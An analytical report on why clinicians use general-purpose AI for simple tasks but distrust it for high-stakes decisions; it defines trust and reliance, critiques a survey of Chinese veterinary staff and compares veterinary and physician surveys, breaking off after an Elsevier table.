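# The adoption paradox: why clinicians use general-purpose AI for simple tasks but distrust it for high-stakes decisions

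## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

The adoption paradox is the claim that clinicians often use general-purpose AI for simple tasks but do not trust it with important clinical decisions. The standard example is a doctor who asks a chatbot for a drug dose several times a day but would never let it settle a diagnosis. Li and Lai (2025) make the claim in *The Adoption Paradox*, after a survey of veterinary staff in China. They call the gap between frequent use for simple tasks and lack of trust for complex ones "the crux of the adoption paradox". The claim is plausible but hard to test, because it combines what people do with a tool and what they think of it, and because it treats "simple" and "important" as opposites when a task can be both.

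The AI in question is mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text. Developers train them on enormous amounts of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) explains that the trained models can summarise, translate, answer questions and follow written instructions for tasks they have not seen before. It also notes that they sometimes produce false statements, called hallucinations, and sometimes repeat users' own opinions back to them. A doctor who asks a model for a dose cannot tell from its fluent wording whether the number is right.

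Companies sell these models in two forms. A general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek, is sold for any task and was not built or validated for medicine. A clinical-specific tool, such as OpenEvidence, is made for clinicians and usually answers from medical sources and cites them. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States used OpenEvidence over two and a half years.

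A tool labeled "clinical-specific" is meant for clinical use, but it does not necessarily give better answers than a general one. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports a study in Nature Medicine in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), however, the dedicated tool OpenEvidence scored above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy and verifiability. Its margin was especially wide among raters who already used it, so habit may account for some of the lead. A doctor who avoids ChatGPT for diagnosis but uses OpenEvidence instead does not distrust AI in general, and evidence about one kind of tool does not necessarily apply to the other.

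### Use, trust and reliance

"Use" means giving a task to an AI tool, whatever the person then does with the answer. Trust and reliance need more careful definitions, and the standard ones come from research that predates chatbots.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews work on why people follow or ignore autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could come to harm. So a doctor who already knows a dose needs no trust to read it off a screen. Reliance is behaviour, which in the clinic means acting on the tool's answer. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a tool produce an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention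 leads to an action if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

A second definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The paper is about managers and employees, and its definition assumes that the trusted party acts of its own will, so it fits software less well than Lee and See's does. The paper usefully adds risk. In its model, a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation, and takes the risk only if her trust is greater.

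The comparison matters because two doctors can behave alike for different reasons. Suppose one doctor's trust in a chatbot is 6 out of 10 for every task. She rates the risk of a routine dose question at 3 and the risk of a chest-pain diagnosis at 9, so she follows the chatbot on the dose but not on the diagnosis. Another doctor rates the risk of both tasks at 5 but trusts the chatbot at 8 for doses and at 4 for diagnoses. She makes the same choices because she thinks the chatbot is worse at diagnosis. Both patterns are reasonable under the theory. Mayer and his co-authors hold that trust is specific to a domain, and that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" Lee and See call the same idea in machines functional specificity, meaning that a person's trust tracks what each function of a system can do.

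In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) connect the two definitions by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. They warn that a questionnaire item such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures the attitude but not the weighing, which is one reason that what people say about trust often conflicts with what they do. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road.

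The doctor with her dose question shows how use, trust and reliance come apart:

- She can use the chatbot without trusting or relying on it. She types the question out of curiosity, then opens the formulary (the reference work that lists drugs and doses) and prescribes what she finds there.
- She can rely on it without trusting it. It is three in the morning, the formulary will not load, and she prescribes the chatbot's dose with misgivings. Mayer and colleagues describe the same thing between people, who may cooperate without trust when they lack an alternative.
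- She can trust it and not use it, because her hospital blocks the website or because asking a colleague is quicker.
- She can even rely on it without having used it herself, if the colleague she asks got the dose from a chatbot.

So we can infer little about clinicians' trust in AI from a high rate of use. Even when they report low trust, we still know little about how many prescriptions follow a chatbot's answer.

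### What "simple" can mean

Li and Lai describe looking up drug dosages as low-stakes and, a few sentences later, contrast simple tasks with complex ones as if this were the same distinction. Tasks differ in at least three ways. Difficulty is how much knowledge and reasoning a person or a model needs to get the answer right. Stakes are how much harm a wrong answer would do if someone acted on it. Checkability is how quickly and reliably a person can find out whether the answer is right. Some ordinary clinical tasks show that these properties vary separately.

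| Task | Difficulty | Stakes | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording an appointment reminder in plain language | Low | Low | High: reading it is enough |
| Looking up a child's morphine dose | Low | High | High: the formulary has it |
| Summarising a long patient record | Low | High | Low: a missing allergy is invisible to anyone who has not read the record |
| Finding the billing code for an unusual operation | High | Low for the patient | High: the code book has it |
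| Suggesting a rare disease that one blood test can confirm | High | High | High: order the test |
| Deciding whether a frail patient should have major surgery | High | High | Low: nobody sees how the other choice would have gone |

If a doctor uses AI for the reminder but refuses it for the surgery, any explanation fits her behaviour, because the two tasks differ on all three properties. The explanations predict different behaviour for the tasks in the middle rows. A doctor who cares mainly about stakes should be as wary of using AI for the morphine dose as for the surgery. A doctor who cares mainly about checkability should be comfortable using it for the morphine dose and the rare disease but worried about using it for the record summary, even though most people would call that paperwork simple.

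There is some evidence that people treat stakes and checkability as different things. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) compares several fields, including law and medicine, and lists factors that lead decision-makers to use or avoid AI tools. It finds that people may consider models more trustworthy where wrong outputs are easy to spot. It treats the consequences for the decision-maker as a separate factor, and in law and medicine the fear of extra liability may make people hesitate. Those consequences differ slightly from the stakes as defined above, which concern harm in general and, in a clinic, mainly harm to the patient. A doctor may reject a chatbot's diagnosis because the patient could suffer or because the doctor could be sued, and a survey that asks only about "high-stakes decisions" will not separate these motives.

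How easily clinicians can check an answer also depends on their expertise. A cardiologist can quickly judge an answer about heart failure but may have no quick way to judge one about a skin disease. This matters because the study that Harvard Medical School describes found that clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty.

### What surveys, query records and experiments can show

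Surveys are the only practical way to learn about attitudes, and they reach clinicians who never use AI tools. But they rely on what people say about themselves, and respondents misremember, guess and present themselves favorably. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 American physicians, states that its data are self-reported and that each percentage covers only those who answered that question. Many other surveys use a convenience sample, meaning respondents who were easy to reach, such as visitors to a conference, so their results may not hold for the whole profession.

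The more serious problem for the paradox is that separate survey totals don't show whether the same clinicians both use AI and distrust it. Suppose a survey of 100 clinicians finds 70 who use a chatbot and 40 who would not trust one with a diagnosis. The number who do both could be anywhere from 10, if the 40 sceptics include all 30 non-users, to 40, if every sceptic is a user. Only a cross-tabulation, a count of how the same respondents answered both questions, can show the actual number. The paradox as Li and Lai describe it needs a within-person gap, in which the same person uses AI for one task and declines to trust it for another. If the clinicians who use AI are not the ones who distrust it, the profession is divided but no individual in it is behaving oddly.

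Query records, the logs of what clinicians type into a tool, don't depend on clinicians' memory or on how they want to present themselves. They can also be very large. The OpenEvidence study covers 270 million queries, which the researchers sorted by purpose with the help of a large language model. Logs are good evidence of use, but they don't record the questions a doctor decided not to ask, and they usually don't record what she did after reading the answer. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the same study, notes that the study measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor any effect on patients, and that three of its authors work for the company. A log from one product also omits whatever the same clinician asked elsewhere, so someone who takes diagnoses to OpenEvidence and letters to ChatGPT would look like two different people in the two companies' data.

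To measure reliance, researchers give participants cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and record who follows it. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means acting on a wrong answer that one could have rejected. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct answer. Both are hard to study without deliberate errors, because a doctor who follows good advice may have judged it well or may not have judged it at all.

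Reliance on AI is hard to measure because people can agree with its advice without relying on it. In the experiment in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), participants made a choice, saw the AI's advice and chose again. Someone who picked option A, saw the AI recommend A and stayed with A may not have relied on the AI. The researchers therefore also used an adjusted measure that excludes such cases, and a difference between two experimental groups on the main measure disappeared. On the adjusted measure, people who reported more trust in AI in everyday life took its advice more often, and people who had done better on practice questions took it less often. Stated trust therefore seems to predict something about behaviour, although trusting AI in everyday life is very different from trusting a particular medical answer.

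Experiments also have a limit, because both definitions of trust require that the person has something to lose. A participant who misreads a case on a screen harms no patient and faces no lawsuit, so she may perceive less risk than she would on a ward and follow the AI more readily. Or she may check its answers more than usual because she knows researchers are watching.

### What a full demonstration would need

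Suppose a doctor could use a chatbot for two tasks, doses and diagnoses. There are four things to know about her: whether she uses it for each task and whether she trusts it on each. The claim covers only two of these, that she uses it for doses and that she does not trust it on diagnoses.

The claim covers a clinician's use of AI for simple tasks and her distrust of it for high-stakes decisions. It leaves out whether she trusts it on the simple tasks and whether she uses it for the high-stakes ones, and its meaning depends on both. If she trusts a chatbot on doses and never asks it for a diagnosis, she uses it where she trusts it, and there is little to explain. If she asks it about diagnoses every day and still distrusts the answers, she is using it for a task on which she doesn't trust it. She may be checking every answer, or she may be relying on the tool against her own judgement, and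 only a record of what she did next would show which. She may also distrust it on doses but ask anyway, because checking a suggested dose is faster than working one out herself.

A convincing study would measure both use and trust in the same people, task by task. It would draw them at random from a professional register and ask about general-purpose models and clinical-specific tools separately. Someone other than the respondents should rate each task's difficulty, stakes and checkability beforehand. Otherwise clinicians may call a task simple because they already give it to a chatbot, which would make the claim true by definition. The study also needs a separate question on perceived risk, because researchers using Mayer and colleagues' model cannot otherwise distinguish low trust from high risk. Mayer and colleagues insist that researchers measure risk-taking as actual behaviour, not willingness,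 so a study of AI should add query logs and a few planted errors.

An ordinary questionnaire could cover most of this. For each task, it would ask how often the respondent gave that task to a general-purpose model in the past month and how strongly they expect the answer to be good enough to act on.

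## The survey of Chinese veterinary staff that named the paradox

*The adoption paradox for veterinary professionals in China* (Li and Lai, 2026) reports questionnaire answers from 455 people who work in Chinese veterinary medicine. Of these, 71.0% had used AI tools at work, and 44.6% of those users rated their familiarity with the technology as low. This combination is the paradox in the version published in *Frontiers in Veterinary Science* in March 2026. The claim that clinicians use chatbots for simple tasks but distrust them for important ones is an interpretation in the paper's discussion section. The survey did not ask people, task by task, how often they used AI and whether they trusted it. Its results support the claim only weakly, and some suggest the opposite.

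### Who answered

Veterinarians made up 81.5% of the respondents. Most of the others were technicians, nurses and assistants (5.9%), clinic managers (4.0%) and students (2.9%). Most respondents were young, with 57.8% born in the 1990s. About 70% had between one and ten years of experience. Nearly nine in ten worked in pet clinics, so the survey has almost no data on vets who treat farm animals.

Li and Lai recruited respondents between May and July 2025. They approached people at the West East Small Animal Veterinary Conference, a large national meeting for which Lai works, and circulated the questionnaire online through the networks of the Chinese Veterinary Medical Association. Recipients could pass the link on, so nobody knows how many people saw it or what the response rate was.

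Li and Lai put the margin of error at about five percentage points. That would be right for a random sample of 455 people, but they used a convenience sample of conference-goers, and the formula doesn't account for the resulting bias. They accept that their respondents are probably more engaged and better with technology than other vets, which may have raised the figures for use and familiarity. It may also have lowered the figures for distrust.

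### How the paradox changed

The first preprint, posted in October 2025, presents the paradox as a contrast between countries. A larger share of the Chinese staff used AI than of the North American staff in an earlier survey (71.0% against 39.2%), but a smaller share called themselves familiar with it. The contrast between simple and complex tasks, which is central to the paradox, appears only in the discussion, supported by answers to open-ended questions.

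The table comparing the two countries mistakenly listed Chinese familiarity as 55.4%, which is the share who were *un*familiar (51.2% "not very familiar" and 4.2% "completely unfamiliar"). The published table gives the correct figure, 44.6%. The mistake weakened the paper's case by making the gap with the North American figure of 83.8% appear to be 28 points instead of 39.

By coincidence, the figure 44.6% appears in the published article with two meanings. Of all 455 respondents, 203 (44.6%) called themselves familiar with AI, and of the 323 who had used AI at work, 144 (44.6%) called themselves unfamiliar with it.

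In the published article the paradox is mainly about those 144 people, who use AI while knowing little about it. Li and Lai give the full counts:

| Self-rated familiarity | Had used AI at work | Had not | Share who had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very familiar | 42 | 2 | 95.5% |
| Somewhat familiar | 137 | 22 | 86.2% |
| Not very familiar | 138 | 95 | 59.2% |
| Completely unfamiliar | 6 | 13 | 31.6% |

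AI use rises with each level of familiarity. If we combine the top two rows, 88.2% of the familiar respondents had used AI, compared with 57.1% of the unfamiliar ones. Among people who had never used it, 82% were unfamiliar with it, nearly twice the share among users. If familiarity and use were unrelated, we would expect about 179 unfamiliar users, but the survey found 144.

Of the 144, 138 chose "not very familiar" and only 6 chose "completely unfamiliar". The question was about AI in veterinary medicine, and a vet who has put a few questions to a chatbot could reasonably call herself not very familiar with that. This makes it less surprising that so many people use something they say they don't know well. Familiarity is also a poor stand-in for trust, because people may believe everything a chatbot produces when they barely know it and trust it less once they have seen it make mistakes.

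The published article rewords the sentence about the crux. The gap is now between treating AI as an aid and depending on it as a "facilitated diagnostic partner". The dosing example has also changed. The first preprint used looking up a dose as an example of a low-stakes task, while the published article uses dose calculation as an example of a task with verifiable output, because a vet can check the formula. In the terms of the previous section, Li and Lai moved from stakes to checkability. The second account is easier to believe, although it is unclear whether vets and doctors can really check a dose that easily.

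### What the questions measured

Li and Lai included the full questionnaire, in Chinese and English, with their preprint. Comparing it with the results shows that several of the headline figures do not measure what they take them to measure in their discussion.

The 71.0% comes from a yes-or-no question about whether the respondent had ever used AI tools in veterinary practice. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 counts the same as someone who opens it before every consultation. The abstract calls these people "active users", but the question didn't measure how often or how recently they had used AI.

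When asked how often they used AI, 19.8% answered daily and 30.1% weekly. Li and Lai present these as shares of the 323 AI users, but they are more likely shares of all 455 people in the sample, because 137 out of 455 is 30.1% and no whole number out of 323 is. The Chinese wording of the last option also covers people who have never used AI, so non-users could answer too. On that reading, about 227 people used AI at least weekly, which is roughly 70% of users rather than about half, as the article suggests.

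In Question 8, respondents ticked the AI tools or fields they had "known or used". Half (50.1%) ticked diagnosis and treatment, 44.8% ticked calculating and using prescription drugs, and 36.3% ticked treatment planning. Fewer ticked voice-to-text transcription (25.9%) or health records and practice management (20.7%). If these figures measured use alone, they would contradict the claim that clinicians save AI for simple tasks, because diagnosis ranked above drug calculations and low-stakes paperwork came near the bottom.

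These figures don't strictly measure use, though, because a vet who had read about AI diagnosis but never tried it could tick the box. Li and Lai acknowledge that the wording may lead to an overestimate. The overestimate may be larger for diagnosis than for dose calculation, since AI diagnosis gets much more attention at conferences and in the news. The options are also broad. One combines diagnosis with treatment, and another covers both calculating a dose and using the drug. The ranking is therefore evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it.

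The figures for general-purpose models have a different problem, because they measure personal use. Li and Lai report that 67.5% of respondents used DeepSeek and 52.5% used Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, and their discussion describes vets using such tools to streamline clinical work. But these figures come from Question 9, which was about AI tools that respondents had used in their *personal* lives, a qualification missing from the caption of the published chart. The 67.5% would include a vet who used DeepSeek only for recipes. Many respondents very likely used DeepSeek at work too, but the survey didn't measure how many did, or how many asked a general-purpose model about a dose or a diagnosis.

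#### The question about trust

Only one question asked directly about trust in a clinical task. Question 17 was "Do You Trust AI Preliminary Diagnosis Without Human Verification?", and it had five possible answers:

- Trust
- Good performance in most cases
- Only trust for simple or common cases
- Don't trust, because AI is only an assistive tool and a human has to check it
- Uncertain

The text of the article gives a figure for only one of the answers, the 30.3% who don't trust an unverified diagnosis. The other 69.7% trusted it to some degree or were uncertain, and the text doesn't break that group down. The third answer, trusting AI on easy cases but not on hard ones, is the closest thing in the questionnaire to the paradox. The number of people who chose it would have shown how common that attitude is, at least within diagnosis.

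The answer that the article does report is hard to interpret as distrust, because it combines a lack of trust with the statements that AI assists and that a person should check it, both of which an enthusiastic user could accept. A vet who asks a chatbot about every difficult case and then orders tests to confirm its suggestion would probably choose this answer. Question 20, about expanding the use of AI, has a similar slant. Respondents could answer that they were not considering it, that they were uncertain, or that they would consider it but use it cautiously, with no option for an unqualified yes.

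The article also doesn't cross-tabulate trust with tasks, so readers can't tell whether the people who use AI for doses are the same people who distrust it for diagnosis. About 138 respondents chose the distrustful answer, and 132 had never used AI at work. Depending on how many of those 132 chose the distrustful answer, between about 6 and 138 users distrusted unverified diagnoses, or 2% to 43% of all users. Of the 204 people who ticked dose calculation, anywhere from zero to 138 could have chosen the distrustful answer.

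The totals show that many respondents used AI while doubting its reliability. Concern about reliability was the most common obstacle that respondents named, at 54.3%, or about 247 people. Since 323 of the 455 respondents had used AI at work, at least 115 people, more than a third of the users, must have both used it and seen its reliability as an obstacle to using AI in clinics. The survey cannot show that these doubts depend on the task. Respondents had mixed feelings about diagnosis itself. Better diagnostic accuracy was among AI's main benefits for 56.7% of them, so at least 50 people named both accuracy as a benefit and reliability as an obstacle.

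### The authors' explanations

Li and Lai attribute the high use partly to age, since young vets grew up with digital tools, and partly to need. Vets in the United States and Canada need a doctoral degree and can refer difficult cases to board-certified specialists. In China, the route to a licence usually begins with a bachelor's degree or a vocational school associate degree, and specialists are harder to reach. A vet with a puzzling case and nobody to ask may turn to a chatbot for a second opinion. Li and Lai call this "inside-out" adoption because it begins with the core of clinical work, and contrast it with an "outside-in" pattern in North America, where clinics started with paperwork.

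The paper attributes the distrust to an "interpretability gap", meaning that vets can't follow how a general-purpose model got from the symptoms to its answer or see where its information came from. For example, a vet can test for each disease on a model's list of possible diagnoses, but she may not notice that the model left out a rare and dangerous one. The paper suggests that this opacity makes experienced vets cautious, while less trained vets may overlook it because the tool is so useful. Vets therefore stay in a "comfort zone", using AI where they can verify the output or where they only want first ideas to examine.

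These explanations are in tension. If Chinese vets turn to AI because they lack training and specialists, then they are using it for the hard decisions that, according to the paradox, they avoid using it for. Both could be true if vets ask for a diagnosis and then check it, which is plausible, but the survey had no questions about checking or about whether respondents could follow a model's reasoning. In the open-ended answers that Li and Lai quote, respondents call the tools "sometimes wrong" and "too basic". Those complaints are about accuracy and depth, and a vet could make them about a perfectly transparent tool.

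The authors more or less concede that the idea about experience is also a guess, because too many of their respondents were early in their careers for a detailed comparison of trust by experience. Other answers suggest a simpler reason for hesitation, a lack of training and knowledge, which was the second most common obstacle (49.5%). More training was the change that most respondents thought would increase their use (59.1%).

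### The North American survey and why the comparison fails

Both the questionnaire and the comparison between countries come from an earlier study, *Familiarity with artificial intelligence drives optimism and adoption among veterinary professionals* (Danylenko, Gabor and Voegeli, 2025). It surveyed members of the American Animal Hospital Association, which accredits veterinary hospitals, and the professional network of Digitail, a veterinary software company. The survey ran from 19 December 2023 to 8 January 2024 and received 3,968 responses. Of the respondents, 39.2% had used AI in a veterinary setting. GlobalPETS's *Almost 40% of vets are using AI tools* reports that 69.5% of those users did so daily or weekly, close to the 70% that the Chinese figures imply after correcting the base.

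The two surveys look very different when one compares the tasks.

| Task | China, 2025 | North America, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing or detecting disease | 50.1% | 34.1% |
| Drug doses and prescriptions | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Planning treatment | 36.3% | 31.1% |
| Informing and educating clients | 35.6% | 31.7% |
| Transcribing speech | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| Imaging and radiology | 24.8% | 39.0% |
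| Record-keeping and administration | 20.7% | 39.0% |

The data don't establish that Chinese vets trust AI with medical work while North American vets trust it with clerical work. Li and Lai warn against comparing the two groups directly, and they ran no statistical tests on the difference, partly because they had no access to the raw North American data.

The most obvious difference between the surveys is who answered them. Only 24.3% of the North American respondents were veterinarians, compared with 81.5% of the Chinese ones. Of the North American respondents, 37.7% were technicians and assistants, 13.6% students, 11.0% managers and executives, and 6.7% receptionists. Receptionists don't need to calculate doses but may use AI for records, so a sample with more receptionists and managers will lean towards administrative uses even if vets in both places use AI the same way. Veterinarians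 and executives were also more likely than technicians to be optimistic about AI, according to Today's Veterinary Business.

The dates matter nearly as much. The North American survey closed about sixteen months before the Chinese one opened, and AI use was growing fast in between. *Working Smarter, Not Harder with AI*, a slide deck from the veterinary diagnostics company IDEXX, includes a spring 2025 poll by VHMA, an American association of veterinary hospital managers. In that poll, 73% said their hospital used AI in its operations, close to the 71.0% in China at about the same time. The poll asked about hospitals, not the respondents' own use, so the figures aren't equivalent, but they suggest that much of the gap in overall use was due to timing.

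The task percentages may not have the same base either. The Chinese figures are shares of all respondents. The North American figures are probably shares of the people who had used AI, or else they include people who had only heard of a use. If they were shares of all respondents who had used AI for each task, then practically every user had used it for imaging, since 39.2% had used AI at all and the figure for imaging is 39.0%. The same would be true of record-keeping, and nearly true of transcription, which is hard to believe.

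Finally, translation may account for some of the 39-point gap in familiarity. The Chinese option translated as "somewhat familiar" is *bijiao shuxi*, which is closer to "fairly familiar", a slightly stronger claim. Li and Lai had an independent translator put the questionnaire back into English, but a small shift like this can go unnoticed in a back-translation.

One result is more robust because it compares tasks within each sample. Doses, the example people most often use to illustrate the paradox, were the second most common of the seven uses in China but the least common in the larger North American survey. The mix of jobs may partly explain the low ranking there too.

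#### The North American picture in 2026

A follow-up to the North American survey shows how quickly these numbers go out of date. Digitail and the American Animal Hospital Association surveyed 1,730 professionals in the United States and Canada in July and August 2026 for Digitail's *The State of AI in Veterinary Medicine* (2026). The share using AI had risen from 39.2% to 83.7%, and 88.3% of users did so daily or weekly.

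The rise is probably real, but the two figures may not count the same thing. Digitail describes the remaining 16.3% as respondents whose *practice* had not used AI, so the 83.7% may include people who don't use it themselves but whose colleagues do. Respondents at practices with AI estimated that an average of 44% of the team used it. Digitail also has an interest in the result, since its release on the earlier survey, *39.2% of Veterinary Professionals Use AI Tools in Their Practice*, describes its software as having built-in AI.

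Use of AI doubled between the two surveys, but worry hardly fell. Reliability and accuracy were still the most common concern in 2026, cited by 67.4% of respondents, compared with 70.3% in the published results of the earlier survey. Since 83.7% used AI, at least half of the respondents must have both used it and worried about its reliability. This is the same combination as in China, on a larger scale, which weakens the idea that Chinese conditions produced it.

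The 2026 survey also comes closer than the Chinese one to showing a difference between tasks. Clinical documentation was by far the most common use, followed by client messages and marketing, while using AI to read X-rays, laboratory samples and cells was less common. Satisfaction was also highest with AI that drafts and communicates, and lower with AI that interprets images and samples. But the tools for interpreting images are mostly specialised products, not chatbots, and vets may be less satisfied with them simply because they work less well, which would not be paradoxical.

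MyChesCo's *Instinct Science Surveys Show AI Adoption, Staffing Strains in Vet Care* reports a similar ranking from a survey by another software company, Instinct Science. Among general practices, 48% reported using AI, mainly for medical records and notes (63%), followed by diagnostic support (38%). That 38% is high for a task that clinicians supposedly won't give to AI.

### Knowledge, trust and tasks in other veterinary surveys

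Low familiarity with AI alongside a favourable view of it is not unique to China. Ofer, Pearl, Singh and Appleby (2026) surveyed a broad range of veterinary workers and students, mainly about AI in diagnostic imaging. According to the newsletter VetSummary's *Vet Workers And AI*, most respondents had little formal training and only a basic understanding of AI, yet they were generally optimistic, and more than half expected it to be good for veterinary radiology. Many didn't know whether their own workplace used AI. Every survey in this section may therefore undercount AI use, because people can't report using a tool they don't recognise as AI.

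In that study, trust was closely tied to peer-reviewed research, clinical trials and independent validation. This offers a simpler explanation for the Chinese results. Vets who want to see validation before they trust a tool will be wary of using a general-purpose model for diagnosis, a purpose it was neither sold nor tested for, even if they never think about stakes or opacity. Like Li and Lai, though, Ofer and her co-authors used a convenience sample and self-reported data.

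Overall rates of use can also hide large differences between groups, as in a small Hong Kong survey, *Perceptions of AI in veterinary medicine* (2026).

Most of its 79 respondents were students and teachers, and only 15 were practising vets. Overall, 69.6% had used AI for veterinary tasks, almost the same as in the Chinese survey, but 10 of the 15 practising vets never had. Fifteen people are far too few to generalise from, but the example shows why a usage rate for "veterinary professionals" may not reflect how many clinicians use AI.

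Students use some kinds of AI far more than others. In *Integrating artificial intelligence into veterinary education* (2025), 49.9% of the students surveyed used text-generating AI every week, while 64.7% had never used AI for diagnosis from images. Their other answers suggest that this gap, though it resembles the paradox, comes from unfamiliarity with the imaging tools rather than distrust. More than two-thirds (68.0%) did not know enough about those tools to have an opinion of them, and 65.9% of those who did have an opinion were satisfied.

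People's trust in AI can be high when they judge a particular answer rather than AI in general. *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners' medical questions* had 201 participants, 43 of them veterinarians, compare answers from ChatGPT and from a vet in two scenarios. Overall, 88% trusted ChatGPT's answers and 80% trusted the vet's. The largest group was 58 members of the public, so these totals may not hold for the vets. Still, a respondent who answers "don't trust" on a questionnaire about unverified diagnoses might well accept a specific answer that seems sensible.

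An Australian survey comes closer to testing the claim than any other veterinary survey. In *Australian perspectives on artificial intelligence in veterinary practice*, Currie, Hespell and Carstens asked 84 veterinarians and radiography professionals about AI one task at a time. Respondents accepted it more readily for registering patients, triage and dispensing than for surgery and interpreting images. This is the pattern the paradox predicts, and it comes from respondents who judged the tasks side by side, as Li and Lai's did not. But the more accepted tasks weren't all low-stakes, since triage decides which animal a vet sees first and a dispensing error can kill. The survey also covered only which tasks respondents would let AI take over, not whether they already used a chatbot for any of them.

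## Surveys of doctors in the United States, Britain and worldwide

Surveys show that doctors use AI more for reading research and writing letters than for diagnosis. There is much less evidence that they distrust it for important decisions, partly because hardly any surveys measure trust separately for each task. In most of the surveys, roughly a quarter of the doctors who use AI use it for diagnosis. This is hard to see in the published figures because some are percentages of all doctors and others are percentages of doctors who already use AI.

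### American doctors

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and early February 2026. It gave them a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which ones they "currently incorporate" into their practice. The 2026 percentages below are shares of the 1,342 doctors who answered this question, including those who don't use AI.

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
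| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

In its summary, the association says that over 80% of doctors use AI professionally. The exact figure, 81%, covers awareness as well as use. It combines the 72% who picked at least one use from the list with the 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offers, so it includes doctors who don't know whether their hospital has any AI tools. The better measure of use is 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

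Even that trend is approximate. The 2026 survey listed two more uses than the earlier one, and its results, unlike the earlier ones, include people who left the survey partway. About a fifth of the 2026 participants did not answer the question about use. If they were mostly doctors with little interest in AI, the true rate of use is lower than the reported one.

In 2024, doctors used AI for diagnosis almost as often as for research summaries, but by 2026 use for research summaries was 22 points higher. No more than 17% of the doctors can be using AI for both, so at least 22% must be using it for research summaries but not for diagnosis.

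The gap may come from how doctors interpret the survey's categories rather than from distrust. A doctor may take "assistive diagnosis" to mean software that her hospital bought to read scans, so she might tick research summaries if she asks OpenEvidence what could be causing a patient's low sodium. Research summaries can also be high-stakes. The standard of care is the treatment that a competent doctor would give, so a wrong summary of it could do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis.

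Other answers suggest that many doctors want AI's help with diagnosis. They expected AI to benefit diagnostic ability and work efficiency the most. Among doctors who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45% already used AI for it or expected to start by the end of 2026, compared with 70% for research summaries. People often don't do what they tell a survey they will do, but doctors who expect to use AI for diagnosis haven't ruled it out.

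#### Which tasks doctors would leave to patients and AI

In its most detailed question about attitudes, the association asked 1,180 doctors how much they wanted their patients to use AI for nine tasks, on a five-point scale from never to definitely. The table leaves out doctors with no strong feelings.

| What the patient uses AI for | Would sometimes or definitely want this | Would rarely or never want this |
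|---|---|---|
| Questions about medications and side effects | 68% | 17% |
| General health questions | 64% | 15% |
| Personal questions about their own health | 55% | 24% |
| Reviewing the note from their last visit | 50% | 22% |
| Interpreting laboratory results | 43% | 37% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 40% | 35% |
| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 37% | 40% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 31% | 46% |
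| Interpreting pathology results | 31% | 49% |

The order fits the paradox fairly well, with questions about drugs at the top and diagnostic interpretation at the bottom. But approval falls gradually, with no point at which doctors as a group turn against AI. Nearly a third approved even for pathology results, which may show whether a patient has cancer.

Stakes alone don't explain the order either. A patient who stops taking her blood thinner after asking a chatbot about side effects could have a stroke, while one who asks about a pathology report will usually hear from a doctor about it anyway. The ratings also reflect how much doctors trust patients to understand an answer, so they are only indirect evidence of doctors' own trust in AI.

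Sermo, an online network for doctors, asked in its own survey whether patients should ever get AI recommendations that no doctor has reviewed. Only 9% said yes for most situations, 49% would allow it only in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 42% said a doctor should always review them. The answers show that trust depends on the stakes, although the answer options introduced the idea of low risk.

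### Clinicians worldwide

Elsevier, a large medical and scientific publisher, surveys clinicians in many countries every year. The 2025 survey covered 1,781 doctors and 425 nurses in 109 countries. It ran online in March and April, and Elsevier weighted the answers by region and gave doctors and nurses equal weight as groups, according to the health technology news site HIT Consultant (2025). The survey's figures for "clinicians" are therefore roughly the average of the figures for doctors and nurses, even though doctors outnumbered nurses by about four to one.

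According to *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey* (2025), 48% of clinicians had used AI for work, nearly double the 26% of the year before. Only 16% were using it to help make clinical decisions, and a further 48% wanted to. The overall figure covers any use of AI at work, so it is fairer to compare clinical decisions with other single tasks, for which HIT Consultant has the figures. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

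| Task | Use AI for it now | Would like to | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying drug interactions | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Writing letters | 23% | 55% | 22% |
| Writing notes | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| Analysing medical images | 21% | 60% | 19% |
| Making clinical decisions | 16% | 48% | 36% |

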